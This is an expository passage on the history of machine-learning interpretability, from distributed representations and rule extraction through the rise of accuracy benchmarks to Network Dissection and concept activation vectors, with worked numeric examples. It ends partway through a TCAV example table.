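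Hinton tested the network on the four remaining facts, in two runs from different random starting weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. The paper by Rumelhart and colleagues mentions only that the network got all four right. Seven out of eight is far better than guessing among 24 people, but the test was tiny. The network had probably also trained on the other family's version of most of the missing facts.

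### Local and distributed representations

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local if it uses one unit for each thing. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. The family-tree network used a local representation of people in its input and a distributed one in its six-unit layer.

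The four bird photographs from the first section show the difference:

| Photograph | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| A: red wings, conical beak | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 |
| B: red wings, long beak | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
| C: brown wings, conical beak | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 |
| D: brown wings, long beak | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 |

The distributed code needs two units instead of four, and the difference grows quickly with the number of things to represent. Twenty on-off units can represent only 20 things if each thing has its own unit, but 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, if each thing is a pattern across all the units.

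The first unit of the distributed code means "red wings". The second is on for A and D, the pair with no description in common, so this unit has no name. The code still contains beak shape, because the beak is conical whenever the two units match, but someone who checked the units one at a time would miss it. No concept direction would reveal it either. The codes for A and C add up to (1, 1), and so do those for B and D, so the two pairs have the same total score in any direction, and A and C cannot both score higher than B and D. A code whose second unit meant "conical beak" would distinguish the photographs just as well, so the task of distinguishing them does not favor the readable code.

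Distributed codes also let a network generalize from one thing to similar things, which Hinton and colleagues illustrate with apes. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changed weights also affect its predictions about gorillas, because the two animals have similar patterns. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes confine the fact to the part of the pattern that distinguishes chimpanzees. In a purely local code, a new fact about chimpanzees would not affect the gorilla unit.

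A small network learned to link 20 three-letter words to made-up meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which took part in many words. It was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one of those units typically caused a few more errors on several words instead of erasing all knowledge of one word. Spreading words across units in this way is useful if hardware fails, but it also means that no single unit represents a word.

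Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued for a general thesis about connectionist models, which are neural-network models of the mind. On this view, the value of a single unit is a "subsymbol", a feature finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task, and a familiar concept corresponds to a pattern over many units.

### Can a network combine concepts?

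Patterns become ambiguous when a network has to represent two things at once. Suppose it has one unit for each of "red wings", "brown wings", "conical beak" and "long beak". A picture of a red-winged bird with a conical beak and a brown-winged bird with a long beak turns on all four units, but so does a picture of the same birds with their beaks swapped. The code does not record which wings go with which beak, which Hinton and colleagues call the binding problem.

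Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks lacked the internal structure of symbolic expressions. In a symbolic program, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", so one rule can derive the first part of any such pair. A network might have a node labelled "A and B" that activates a node labelled "A", but the first node does not contain the second. The labels are only for the reader, and swapping them would not change the network's behaviour, whereas changing the symbols in a symbolic program changes what it does.

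Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence was systematicity. An English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. This is easy to explain if both thoughts are made of the same parts in different positions. If each thought is a separate node, someone could have one without the other, just as a tourist can memorize one line of a phrase book and not the next. They added that distributed codes don't solve this problem, because a pattern can be spread over many units without having meaningful parts that can be rearranged. They concluded that a network could at best be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

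The family-tree network illustrates the objection. It had separate units for Colin as the first person and Colin as the answer, with no built-in connection between them. The network therefore had to learn "Colin, mother, Victoria" and "Victoria, son, Colin" as two separate facts, although anyone who understands the first and knows Colin's sex can work out the second.

Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* proposed a way to represent a structure as a pattern of numbers. Each role in the structure, and each thing that can fill a role, gets its own list of numbers. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. Adding the bindings together gives a single pattern for the whole structure.

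For example, let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved (0.8, −0.6). "John loves the girl" then takes four units:

| Unit | John as lover | Girl as loved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

"The girl loves John" gives a different pattern, (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4). Scoring each half of the first sentence's pattern against the lover role's code recovers John's code, (1, 2). The first half gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2. Every unit contributes to both bindings, so no single unit stands for John, but anyone who knows the role codes can recover his code exactly, as long as no role's code is a weighted sum of the others.

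Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied, in a chapter of Horgan and Tienson's *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Mind*, that John's code is not present in the summed pattern the way a word is present in a sentence, so the code cannot cause anything. They also argued that a network could use Smolensky's scheme but does not have to, which leaves systematicity unexplained. Fodor (1997) continued to argue the case in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, warned that networks that only imitate symbolic programs would be "just as brittle".

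Smolensky's scheme shows that a distributed code can store a structured description that can be recovered intact. In the example, however, a person chose the role codes. If training produces the codes, someone has to find them before reading the description.

### The symbol grounding problem

Symbolic concepts had a different weakness, because their meaning came from people who already knew the words. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead to more unknown characters. A semantic network likewise links words only to other words. Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols could get meaning of their own.

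Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to the senses. A system would learn to pick out the features in its sensory input that reliably distinguish horses from other things, and this ability would connect the symbol "horse" to actual horses. Symbols defined in terms of these basic ones could then inherit their grounding. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognize a zebra without having seen one before. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the sensory features, and he left combining the symbols to a symbolic process.

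This division of labor suits the strengths of both sides, but using a neural network does not automatically ground a concept. Hinton's family-tree network represented people only as arbitrary units, so its "generation" feature was no more connected to old age than a symbol would have been.

### Turning networks into rules

By the early 1990s, researchers were trying to get readable rules out of trained networks. KBANN, which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin, started with an expert's rough rules and converted them into a network. For a rule that required "red wings and a conical beak", it created a unit with a weight of 4 on each condition and a threshold of 6. Both conditions together gave 8, which turned the unit on, while one gave only 4. For a rule with "or", the threshold was 2, so either condition was enough. KBANN then added weak connections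 to other inputs and trained the network by backpropagation, which could bring in conditions the expert had missed.

Towell and Shavlik's extraction method turned the trained network back into rules. Suppose a trained unit has weights of 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 and 0.1 and a threshold of 6. The method groups the three similar weights and replaces each with their average. It drops the small weight because it cannot change the outcome, then retrains the thresholds. The resulting rule is "at least two of these three conditions must hold". Such "M-of-N" rules are closer to prototypes than to classical definitions.

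Towell and Shavlik's best-known test was to recognize promoters, stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. The data contained 106 sequences, half of them promoters. The biologists' original rules were so strict that they rejected every sequence, so they were right half the time. Towell and Shavlik tested each system on every sequence in turn, after training it on the other 105. KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network made 8 and ID3 made 19. KBANN's lead over the ordinary network is too small to mean much, but its lead over ID3 is substantial. The rules extracted from the KBANN networks were about as accurate as the networks themselves. The list of rules stayed short because the method wrote one rule per unit and most of the units came from the experts' rules.

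The intermediate rules kept the experts' names for their concepts. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that keeping the names assumed that training had not changed what the units meant. The network could give accurate final answers even if this assumption were false, since training could have turned a unit into a detector for something else that was more useful.

TREPAN, which Shavlik published with Mark Craven in the mid-1990s, built a decision tree to imitate a network's outputs without relying on the network's internal structure. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of examples as the branches divide, but TREPAN could generate new cases that fit a branch and get the network's output for each. It first extended the tree where many cases ended up and the tree's outputs often differed from the network's. The tests in the tree could take the M-of-N form, and TREPAN stopped when the tree reached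 a size limit set by the user.

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of new cases on which the tree and the network agreed. On four tasks (heart disease, congressional voting and two kinds of DNA analysis), fidelity ranged from about 86% to 96%. The extracted trees were one to three percentage points less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than trees that C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, learned directly from the data. The extracted trees had only about ten questions on average, although an M-of-N question can involve several attributes and takes longer to read than a simple one.

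TREPAN's fidelity was lowest on promoters, where the tree disagreed with the network on about one sequence in seven. The tree cannot explain the network's output for those sequences. Even complete agreement would not show that the two reach their answers in the same way, because TREPAN does not examine the network's hidden units.

TREPAN's trees were readable because the inputs already had names, such as a patient's blood pressure or a politician's vote on a bill. A tree built the same way from a photograph would test the brightness of individual pixels, so later researchers looked for concepts in the hidden layers of image networks.

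## How task accuracy became the main goal, 1984 to 2019

Craven and Shavlik reported both how often their trees were right and how faithfully the trees imitated a network. Most machine learning papers came to report only accuracy. This change began before the rise of modern neural networks. In 1986, Michalski and colleagues ranked accuracy on new cases above every other criterion for their rule-learning program AQ15. Langley (1986) wrote in *Human and Machine Learning* that researchers who wanted to explain human learning were a minority in the field. Readability had partly been a by-product of symbolic methods, so it was at risk once other methods predicted better.

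### Learning as approximate correctness

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) defined concept learning mathematically. A concept is a Boolean function, which returns true or false for each combination of yes-or-no attributes. The learner can draw random examples of the concept and ask whether any case it chooses is a member. A class of concepts is learnable if a single procedure can find, in a feasible number of steps, a rule that is probably almost right for any concept in the class.

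The number *h* defines "probably" and "almost" exactly. With probability at least 1 − 1/*h*, the rule must accept no non-members and miss at most a fraction 1/*h* of the members, where common kinds of member count more than rare ones.

Suppose birds have ten yes-or-no attributes and the concept joins some conditions with "and". The learner starts with all 20 possible conditions, such as "red wings" and "no red wings", and deletes every condition that an example violates. Valiant proved that 2*h*(*S* + ln *h*) examples are enough, where *S* is the number of conditions that might need deleting and *h* sets the required accuracy and confidence. For *h* = 20, about 920 examples, or 2 × 20 × (20 + 3.0), give the learner at least a 95% chance of missing no more than 5% of the members.

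This guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the examples. In the garden from the first section, every red-winged bird sits at a red feeder. If "at a red feeder" is one of the ten attributes, no example violates that condition, so the learner never deletes it. The resulting rule, "red wings and at a red feeder", misses no red-winged bird in the garden. It therefore meets the definition, although it is not what anyone means by "red wings".

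Valiant still cared about readable form. The definition requires the learned rule to come from the same class as the concept, so a learner of short conjunctions must produce a short conjunction. A year later, Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* gave people's apparent liking for such descriptions as one reason to study them. Valiant also thought that if only simple classes were learnable, a teacher would have to name the intermediate concepts and present them in a sensible order.

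Later theorists showed that insisting on a particular form can make learning much harder. Finding a rule that joins two conjunctions with "or" is infeasible in general if the answer must have that form, unless R = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problem that most theorists doubt. The task becomes feasible if the learner may use another form. For example, "red wings and a conical beak, or brown wings and a long beak" is logically equivalent to this:

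- red or brown wings, and
- red wings or a long beak, and
- a conical beak or brown wings, and
- a conical or long beak.

The second version classifies every bird as the first does but is harder to understand. If accuracy is all that matters, a learner has no reason to prefer the first.

Mitchell's 1997 textbook uses a broader definition, in which a program learns if its performance on some class of tasks, according to some measure, improves with experience. One of Mitchell's examples is a checkers program measured by the percentage of games it wins. The definition allows people's understanding to be the measure but doesn't require it, whereas Michie's stronger criteria of 1988 did.

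The team that tested the "grandparent" rules on students argued in 2018 that definitions like Mitchell's left out comprehensibility because accuracy was easier to measure. This is plausible, since a computer can score a program on a thousand new cases in seconds, while the team needed dozens of students to test a few short rules. But researchers could also easily count the conditions in a rule, which gave them a poor but quick measure of comprehensibility. AQ15's developers reported such counts next to their accuracy figures. Ease of measurement therefore doesn't explain why only accuracy became the standard. Looking at who paid for the research helps explain that.

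### Contests and shared datasets

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the focus on task accuracy to DARPA, the US military's research agency. They interviewed 45 people from the field, searched archives and analyzed 90,000 papers. For decades, DARPA had given large grants to a few leading AI laboratories with little oversight. Some of its managers lacked the technical knowledge to assess the work, and according to one account, they judged projects by how nervous the speakers looked.

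In 1985 program manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings that their programs had never processed, and the team that got the most words right would get the grant. Everyone had to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another, then finds the most probable words. The hidden Markov model won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams joined.

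The score was crude because it ignored how much each word mattered to the sentence's meaning, but it settled a dispute that years of theoretical argument had not. Contests and shared datasets, or benchmarks, then spread to other areas, including handwritten digit recognition. A more readable model earned no extra credit over one with the same score, and according to Koch and Peterson, a record score eventually became nearly required for publication at the main conferences.

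DARPA's contests probably sped up the move to statistics, but it had already begun. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes how Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had worked on statistical speech recognition since the 1970s. The group trained its models partly on 100 million words of legal text, which IBM had made machine-readable while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 its system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence.

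Statistical models could also be readable. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which connect named variables by probabilities. People can trace such a network's conclusion back to the evidence through meaningful relationships. Koch and Peterson found that Bayesian networks and decision trees were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s, after the contests had begun. Benchmarks and readable models coexisted for about 25 years, so benchmarks alone can't have driven readable models out.

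One reason is that researchers using the early datasets often did not have to choose between accuracy and understandability. In 1993, Robert Holte tested rules that used just one attribute each on 16 common datasets. On most of them, the best such rule was about as accurate as the output of the leading learning programs.

Langley (1997), in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, complained that the field had become preoccupied with simple classification and small gains in accuracy. Langley attributed the interest in classification to a public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, which had made experiments very easy, and to companies rewarding work on data mining. Langley objected mainly to the neglect of tasks such as planning and understanding language, rather than to unreadable models. Langley welcomed the field's new openness to neural networks and probabilistic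 methods, because in 1986 most researchers had recognized little besides rules and trees.

### Breiman's case for prediction

The statistician Leo Breiman argued that even researchers who wanted to understand the world should put prediction first. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) describes two ways of working. In one, a statistician assumes that a fairly simple process produced the data, estimates its parameters and interprets them. In the other, the statistician treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians worked in the first way and urged more of them to try the second.

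Breiman's main example was the random forest, which trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and has them vote. Its error rates on new cases were lower than those of a single tree:

| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Soybean diseases | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

A person can follow one tree but not a hundred voting trees. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F, and concluded that simple, readable functions are usually not the most accurate. In the table, the forest's advantage in accuracy varies widely by problem. It made only about a quarter as many errors as the single tree on letters, but gained barely one percentage point on diabetes.

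Breiman also argued that a readable model can mislead. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and several of the resulting models may fit the data almost equally well while suggesting different causes, so someone who reads only one may mistake an arbitrary choice for a discovery. Bradley Efron, another statistician, replied that the paper looked like a case for black boxes and against scientific insight. Breiman thought a complicated model could also provide insight, for instance if researchers scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much the predictions got worse. But this works only if the variables already have meanings, and scrambling one pixel of a photograph would reveal very little.

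### ImageNet

The 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest to classify photographs, made neural networks dominant. Entrants had about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each new image, and it made an error if none was right. AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival team. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, some of which had also trained on additional images. A single network trained without those images had an error rate of about 18%, still far below the best rival's.

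Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet closely resembled a network that Yann LeCun built in 1989. The main difference was scale, since AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights and trained on graphics processors. They found that the number of papers on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) rose sharply in 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level. This rise, the clearest break in their data, came a quarter of a century after the first speech contest. The timing suggests that benchmarks mattered most once one family of methods could keep improving its scores with more data and computing power.

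The runner-up to AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest also used features that had no everyday names. It summarized the statistics of small image patches using formulas that people had designed. Some researchers had already built classifiers on named visual attributes such as "striped", but these were not AlexNet's main rivals. The 2012 result therefore showed that learned features could beat hand-designed ones, but not how well a program that used named concepts could have done with the same data and hardware.

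Cristianini (2014) argues that AI researchers absorb their field's values largely through its success stories, from which they learn what kinds of questions and answers count. ImageNet became one of these stories. By 2015, the best error rate on it had fallen to 3.6%, compared with roughly 5% for a person who had practiced the task.

Even leading advocates of neural networks wanted more from a representation than a good score. In *Representation Learning* (2013), Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent asked for features that would be useful for many tasks, build abstract ideas from simpler ones, and stay the same when irrelevant details changed. They especially wanted a representation to separate the factors that explain the data, such as an object's shape and the light falling on it. These factors could easily match human concepts, but they did not require that anyone be able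 to name them. They also acknowledged that these goals are hard to turn into a training objective, whereas a classifier has the obvious objective of making fewer mistakes.

### Why the loss does not favor readable units

Pursuing accuracy would have cost little if it had produced readable units anyway. A short calculation shows why it often doesn't. Let *h* be the list of numbers in a network's last hidden layer, and let *W* be the table of weights that turns them into a score for each species, so that the scores are *Wh*. Take any table *A* that mixes the numbers in *h* in a way that another table, *A*⁻¹, can undo. Now replace *h* with *Ah* and *W* with *WA*⁻¹:

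(*WA*⁻¹)(*Ah*) = *W*(*A*⁻¹*A*)*h* = *Wh*.

Every photograph gets the same scores as before. The loss depends only on the scores, so it is the same for the original units and the mixed ones.

For example, suppose one unit measures red wings and another a conical beak, and a photograph of a cardinal gives 0.9 and 0.8. If the weights for "cardinal" are 2 and 1, the score is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Let *A* replace the two values with their sum and difference, 1.7 and 0.1. With new weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the score is still 1.5 × 1.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.6. But now one unit measures "red wings plus conical beak" and the other "red wings minus conical beak", and neither is a concept a birdwatcher would use.

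The original value for "red wings" can still be recovered. Scoring the new values along the direction (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.9, which matches it. The calculation is therefore a reason not to expect single units to be readable. Concept directions may still be readable, but someone has to find them.

The argument also assumes that the network can produce *Ah*. If the last hidden layer only multiplies and adds, its weights can be changed to include *A*. But most networks also apply a rule to each unit separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A brown-winged bird with a conical beak has the values 0 and 1, so the difference is −1, which a unit with that rule can't output. Such a rule makes the individual units special, because in general the only harmless changes are reordering them and multiplying each by a positive number. This doesn't make them readable, though. In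 the two-unit code for four birds in the previous section, each unit was simply on or off, and one of them still had no name.

Penalties on large weights also weaken the argument, by an amount that depends on the penalty. Dividing every number in *A* by √2 gives a mixture that preserves lengths and changes the weights for "cardinal" from (2, 1) to about (2.12, 0.71). The squares of the weights add up to 5 in both cases, so a penalty on squared weights is the same for both networks. The absolute values add up to 3 for the original weights and 2.83 for the new ones, so a penalty on absolute values favors the mixed units. For a species that depends only on red wings, with weights (2, 0), the totals are 2 and 2.83, so the same penalty favors the readable units. This penalty tends to favor units that let each species depend on few of them, whether or not those units match concepts people have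 words for.

This explains why rewarding accuracy did not automatically produce readable concepts, but not why the field chose to reward accuracy, which depended on people and institutions.

### What influential papers value

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and recorded which qualities each sentence presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

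| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance, including accuracy and record scores | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Interpretability was rare in the sentences that Birhane and colleagues annotated. They also trained programs to detect every value that appeared in at least 20 of the more than 3,500 sentences, and these values included privacy and security but not interpretability. Some related interest may fall under "understanding (for researchers)", which was more common. That category includes attempts to explain why a training method works, which is different from making a model's concepts readable to its users.

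The annotations required judgment. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of their decisions, but their agreement on each paper's values was only moderate after correcting for chance. Such disagreements are unlikely to explain the wide gap between performance and interpretability. The 96% includes every paper that praised performance in even one sentence, and some of those papers may not have sacrificed anything for accuracy.

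The sample also helps date the shift. Performance was a value in all but four of the 100 papers, so it was a value in nearly all of those from 2008 and 2009, years before AlexNet. Results from the detection programs suggest that performance gradually became a more common value in NeurIPS papers from 1987 onward. Birhane and colleagues advise caution about this trend because the programs made many mistakes, although they detected performance better than most other values. Together, these findings suggest that accuracy was already the dominant value by 2008 and that ImageNet mainly changed which methods could achieve high accuracy.

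### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Many researchers justified unreadable models by saying that readable ones were less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called this claim a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She criticized a chart in a DARPA announcement for showing accuracy falling as explainability rose without any real data behind it.

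One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, and Rudin says that it may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A program from Rudin's group learned a replacement from Florida records that predicts an arrest within two years in three situations:

- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
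- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
- The defendant has more than three prior offenses.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, but neither was very accurate. The example may therefore show only that the available records contain little information about future arrests.

In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler statistical model. But a rule learner trained on the same data had produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma had done better because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers could not check whether the neural network had learned the same dangerous pattern, so they chose the simpler model for use with patients.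 In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up one readable curve for each attribute and a few charts for pairs of attributes. It scored about 86%, slightly above a random forest, and doctors could see the asthma effect and remove it. The earlier gap in accuracy was at least partly due to a shortage of good readable methods.

Rudin also turned Breiman's observation about multiple good models into a general argument for readable ones. If a dataset allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be readable. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. In Mitchell's water-sport example, most of the possible concepts have no exact readable description, so even the best readable description of one of them will make some mistakes.

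Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy analyzed the dispute mathematically in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020). They treated interpretability as a restriction on which models a program can choose. The best model in a restricted set can't be more accurate than the best model overall. But a program with limited data rarely finds the best model, and it may get closer in a smaller set. For example, the best unrestricted model might have an error rate of 5%, while the program finds one with 9%. If the best interpretable model has an error rate of 6% and the program finds one with 7%, the interpretable choice is more accurate. With unlimited data, the program would do better without the restriction. Whether interpretability reduces accuracy depends on the problem, the amount of data and the set of interpretable models.

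Other critics accepted that understandable models could be less accurate and asked whether understanding was worth the lost accuracy. The philosopher Alex John London noted in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. On this view, careful testing can justify relying on an accurate model that nobody understands, and patients may suffer if doctors insist on a less accurate one. The asthma case is a good reply, because a model would have scored better on past patients by using the dangerous pattern. A trial that changed patients' treatment might have exposed the pattern, but patients might have died as a result.

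Rudin's claim was strongest for data whose attributes already have meanings, such as age or number of prior offenses. With photographs, the attributes must first be derived from pixels. A short rule about wings and beaks may be as accurate as a large network if the program can detect wings and beaks reliably, so much of the difficulty of building an accurate, readable model lies in learning those concepts.

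### Priorities after 2019

Some signs suggest that priorities have changed, but they come more from companies and governments than from counts of the values expressed in papers. For *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), three researchers read 100 abstracts and identified ten common values. The list includes performance but not interpretability. The nearest category, "understanding", covers explanations of phenomena and theoretical grounding. The sample was small and covered many areas of computer science, so it can't show whether interest in interpretability has grown within machine learning.

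In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called interpretability urgent and set a goal of using it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a research program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, whose contests had helped make accuracy the common measure. Both are statements of intent, and developers still introduce new models with tables of benchmark scores.

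## Finding concepts inside trained networks, 2012 to 2020

Training a network for accuracy does not favor readable units, but it can still produce them. Hinton's family-tree network learned to track generations because that helped it answer questions about relatives. In 2012, researchers at Google and Stanford reported that a much larger network, trained on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, had a unit that responded to human faces and another that responded to cats. Researchers then began using what are known as post-hoc methods, which search for named concepts in networks already trained for another purpose.

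### Units or random directions?

Researchers usually tried to work out what a unit had learned by looking at the images that gave it its highest values. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did this for AlexNet and for networks that classified handwritten digits. The top images for a unit usually had something visible in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of the digit. But so did the top images for a random direction, which combines all the units in a layer with random weights. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning was in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual units.

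A year later, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported units with clear meanings. They trained a network much like AlexNet on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without object labels. For each unit, online workers looked at the 60 image regions that activated it most, named their common theme and marked the regions that didn't fit. In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of them detected buildings, and six each detected a particular type of lamp.

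The network seems to have learned these objects because they helped it tell scenes apart. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the best clue, but only at 0.54 with how common the object was. Zhou and colleagues also deleted parts of photographs for as long as the network still recognized the scene, and the bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms.

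These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because Szegedy and colleagues compared units with random directions but judged the images by eye, while Zhou and colleagues measured how well the images fit but did not test random directions.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human judges with a calculation. They assembled images labeled for 1,197 concepts, including colors, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels marked the exact pixels that showed the concept.

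A convolutional unit applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its output is a coarse map of where it responds. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the cutoff that only 0.5% of its values exceeded across all positions in all images. They enlarged each map to the size of its image and highlighted the area above the cutoff. Then they scored the unit against every concept by intersection over union (IoU):

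IoU = (area both highlighted and labelled) / (area highlighted, labelled or both).

Suppose a unit highlights 800 pixels, the label "wing" covers 1,200, and 400 pixels are in both. The combined area is 800 + 1,200 − 400 = 1,600 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 400/1,600 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues named each unit after the concept with the highest IoU and counted the unit as a detector for that concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

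This threshold is low, since an overlap of about 8% of either area is enough when the highlighted and labelled areas are equally large. But a much higher threshold would exclude concepts that cover large areas. A unit highlights only about 0.5% of positions, so its IoU for a color that covers a tenth of them cannot exceed 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

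*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) checked the automatic names for units in an AlexNet trained on scenes against human judgment. The table covers the units that people could describe. Its last two columns give the share of descriptions that a new group of people accepted.

| Layer | Describable units | Color | Texture | Object | Human description accepted | Automatic name accepted |
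|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Colors and textures dominate the early layers, and objects dominate the later ones. The automatic names are best in the last layer, but people still rejected 29% of them there. One reason is that the method can only choose from labelled concepts, so a unit that detects anything else gets a poor name or none.

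How a network was trained also affected which concepts it had detectors for. A network that learned to add color to black-and-white photographs had almost no color detectors, since its input contained no color. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales units' values during training, raised accuracy on scenes from about 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of concepts with a detector.

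To test the claim about random directions, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of the last convolutional layer. Like the table *A* in the previous section, the rotation mixes the units without changing the network's answers. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. When the researchers retrained the later layers, accuracy was nearly the same with the mixed units (51.7%) as with the originals (51.9%).

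Single units are therefore much easier to interpret than random directions. Szegedy and colleagues probably missed the difference because they looked only at top images. After the rotation, the top images for one combination consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than the original head unit's.

A well-chosen combination of units could still match a concept better than any single unit, so the experiment does not show that single units are the best place to look. Many units also respond to several unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), for example, describes a unit whose ideal image was a cross between a yellow dog and a bathtub. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites such units as a main reason researchers came to prefer directions to single units. One explanation is superposition, in which a network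 stores more features than it has units, so the features have to share units.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to find a direction for any concept a user can illustrate. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), has four steps:

1. The user collects images that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random images.
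2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their representations in one layer of the network. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the concept images.
3. For each image *x* of a class such as "cardinal", the program calculates how fast the class score *h* would change if the image's representation *f*(*x*) moved slightly along *v*. This directional derivative is *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*, where ∇*h* lists the rate of change for each unit.
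4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

Take a layer with two units, whose values are *a* and *b*. Suppose the classifier answers "red wings" whenever 4*a* + 3*b* is more than 10. The direction at right angles to this boundary is (4, 3), and dividing by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6). The rates of change differ between photographs because the later layers are not linear:

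| Cardinal photograph | Rates of change for the two units | *S*(*x*) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 | yes |
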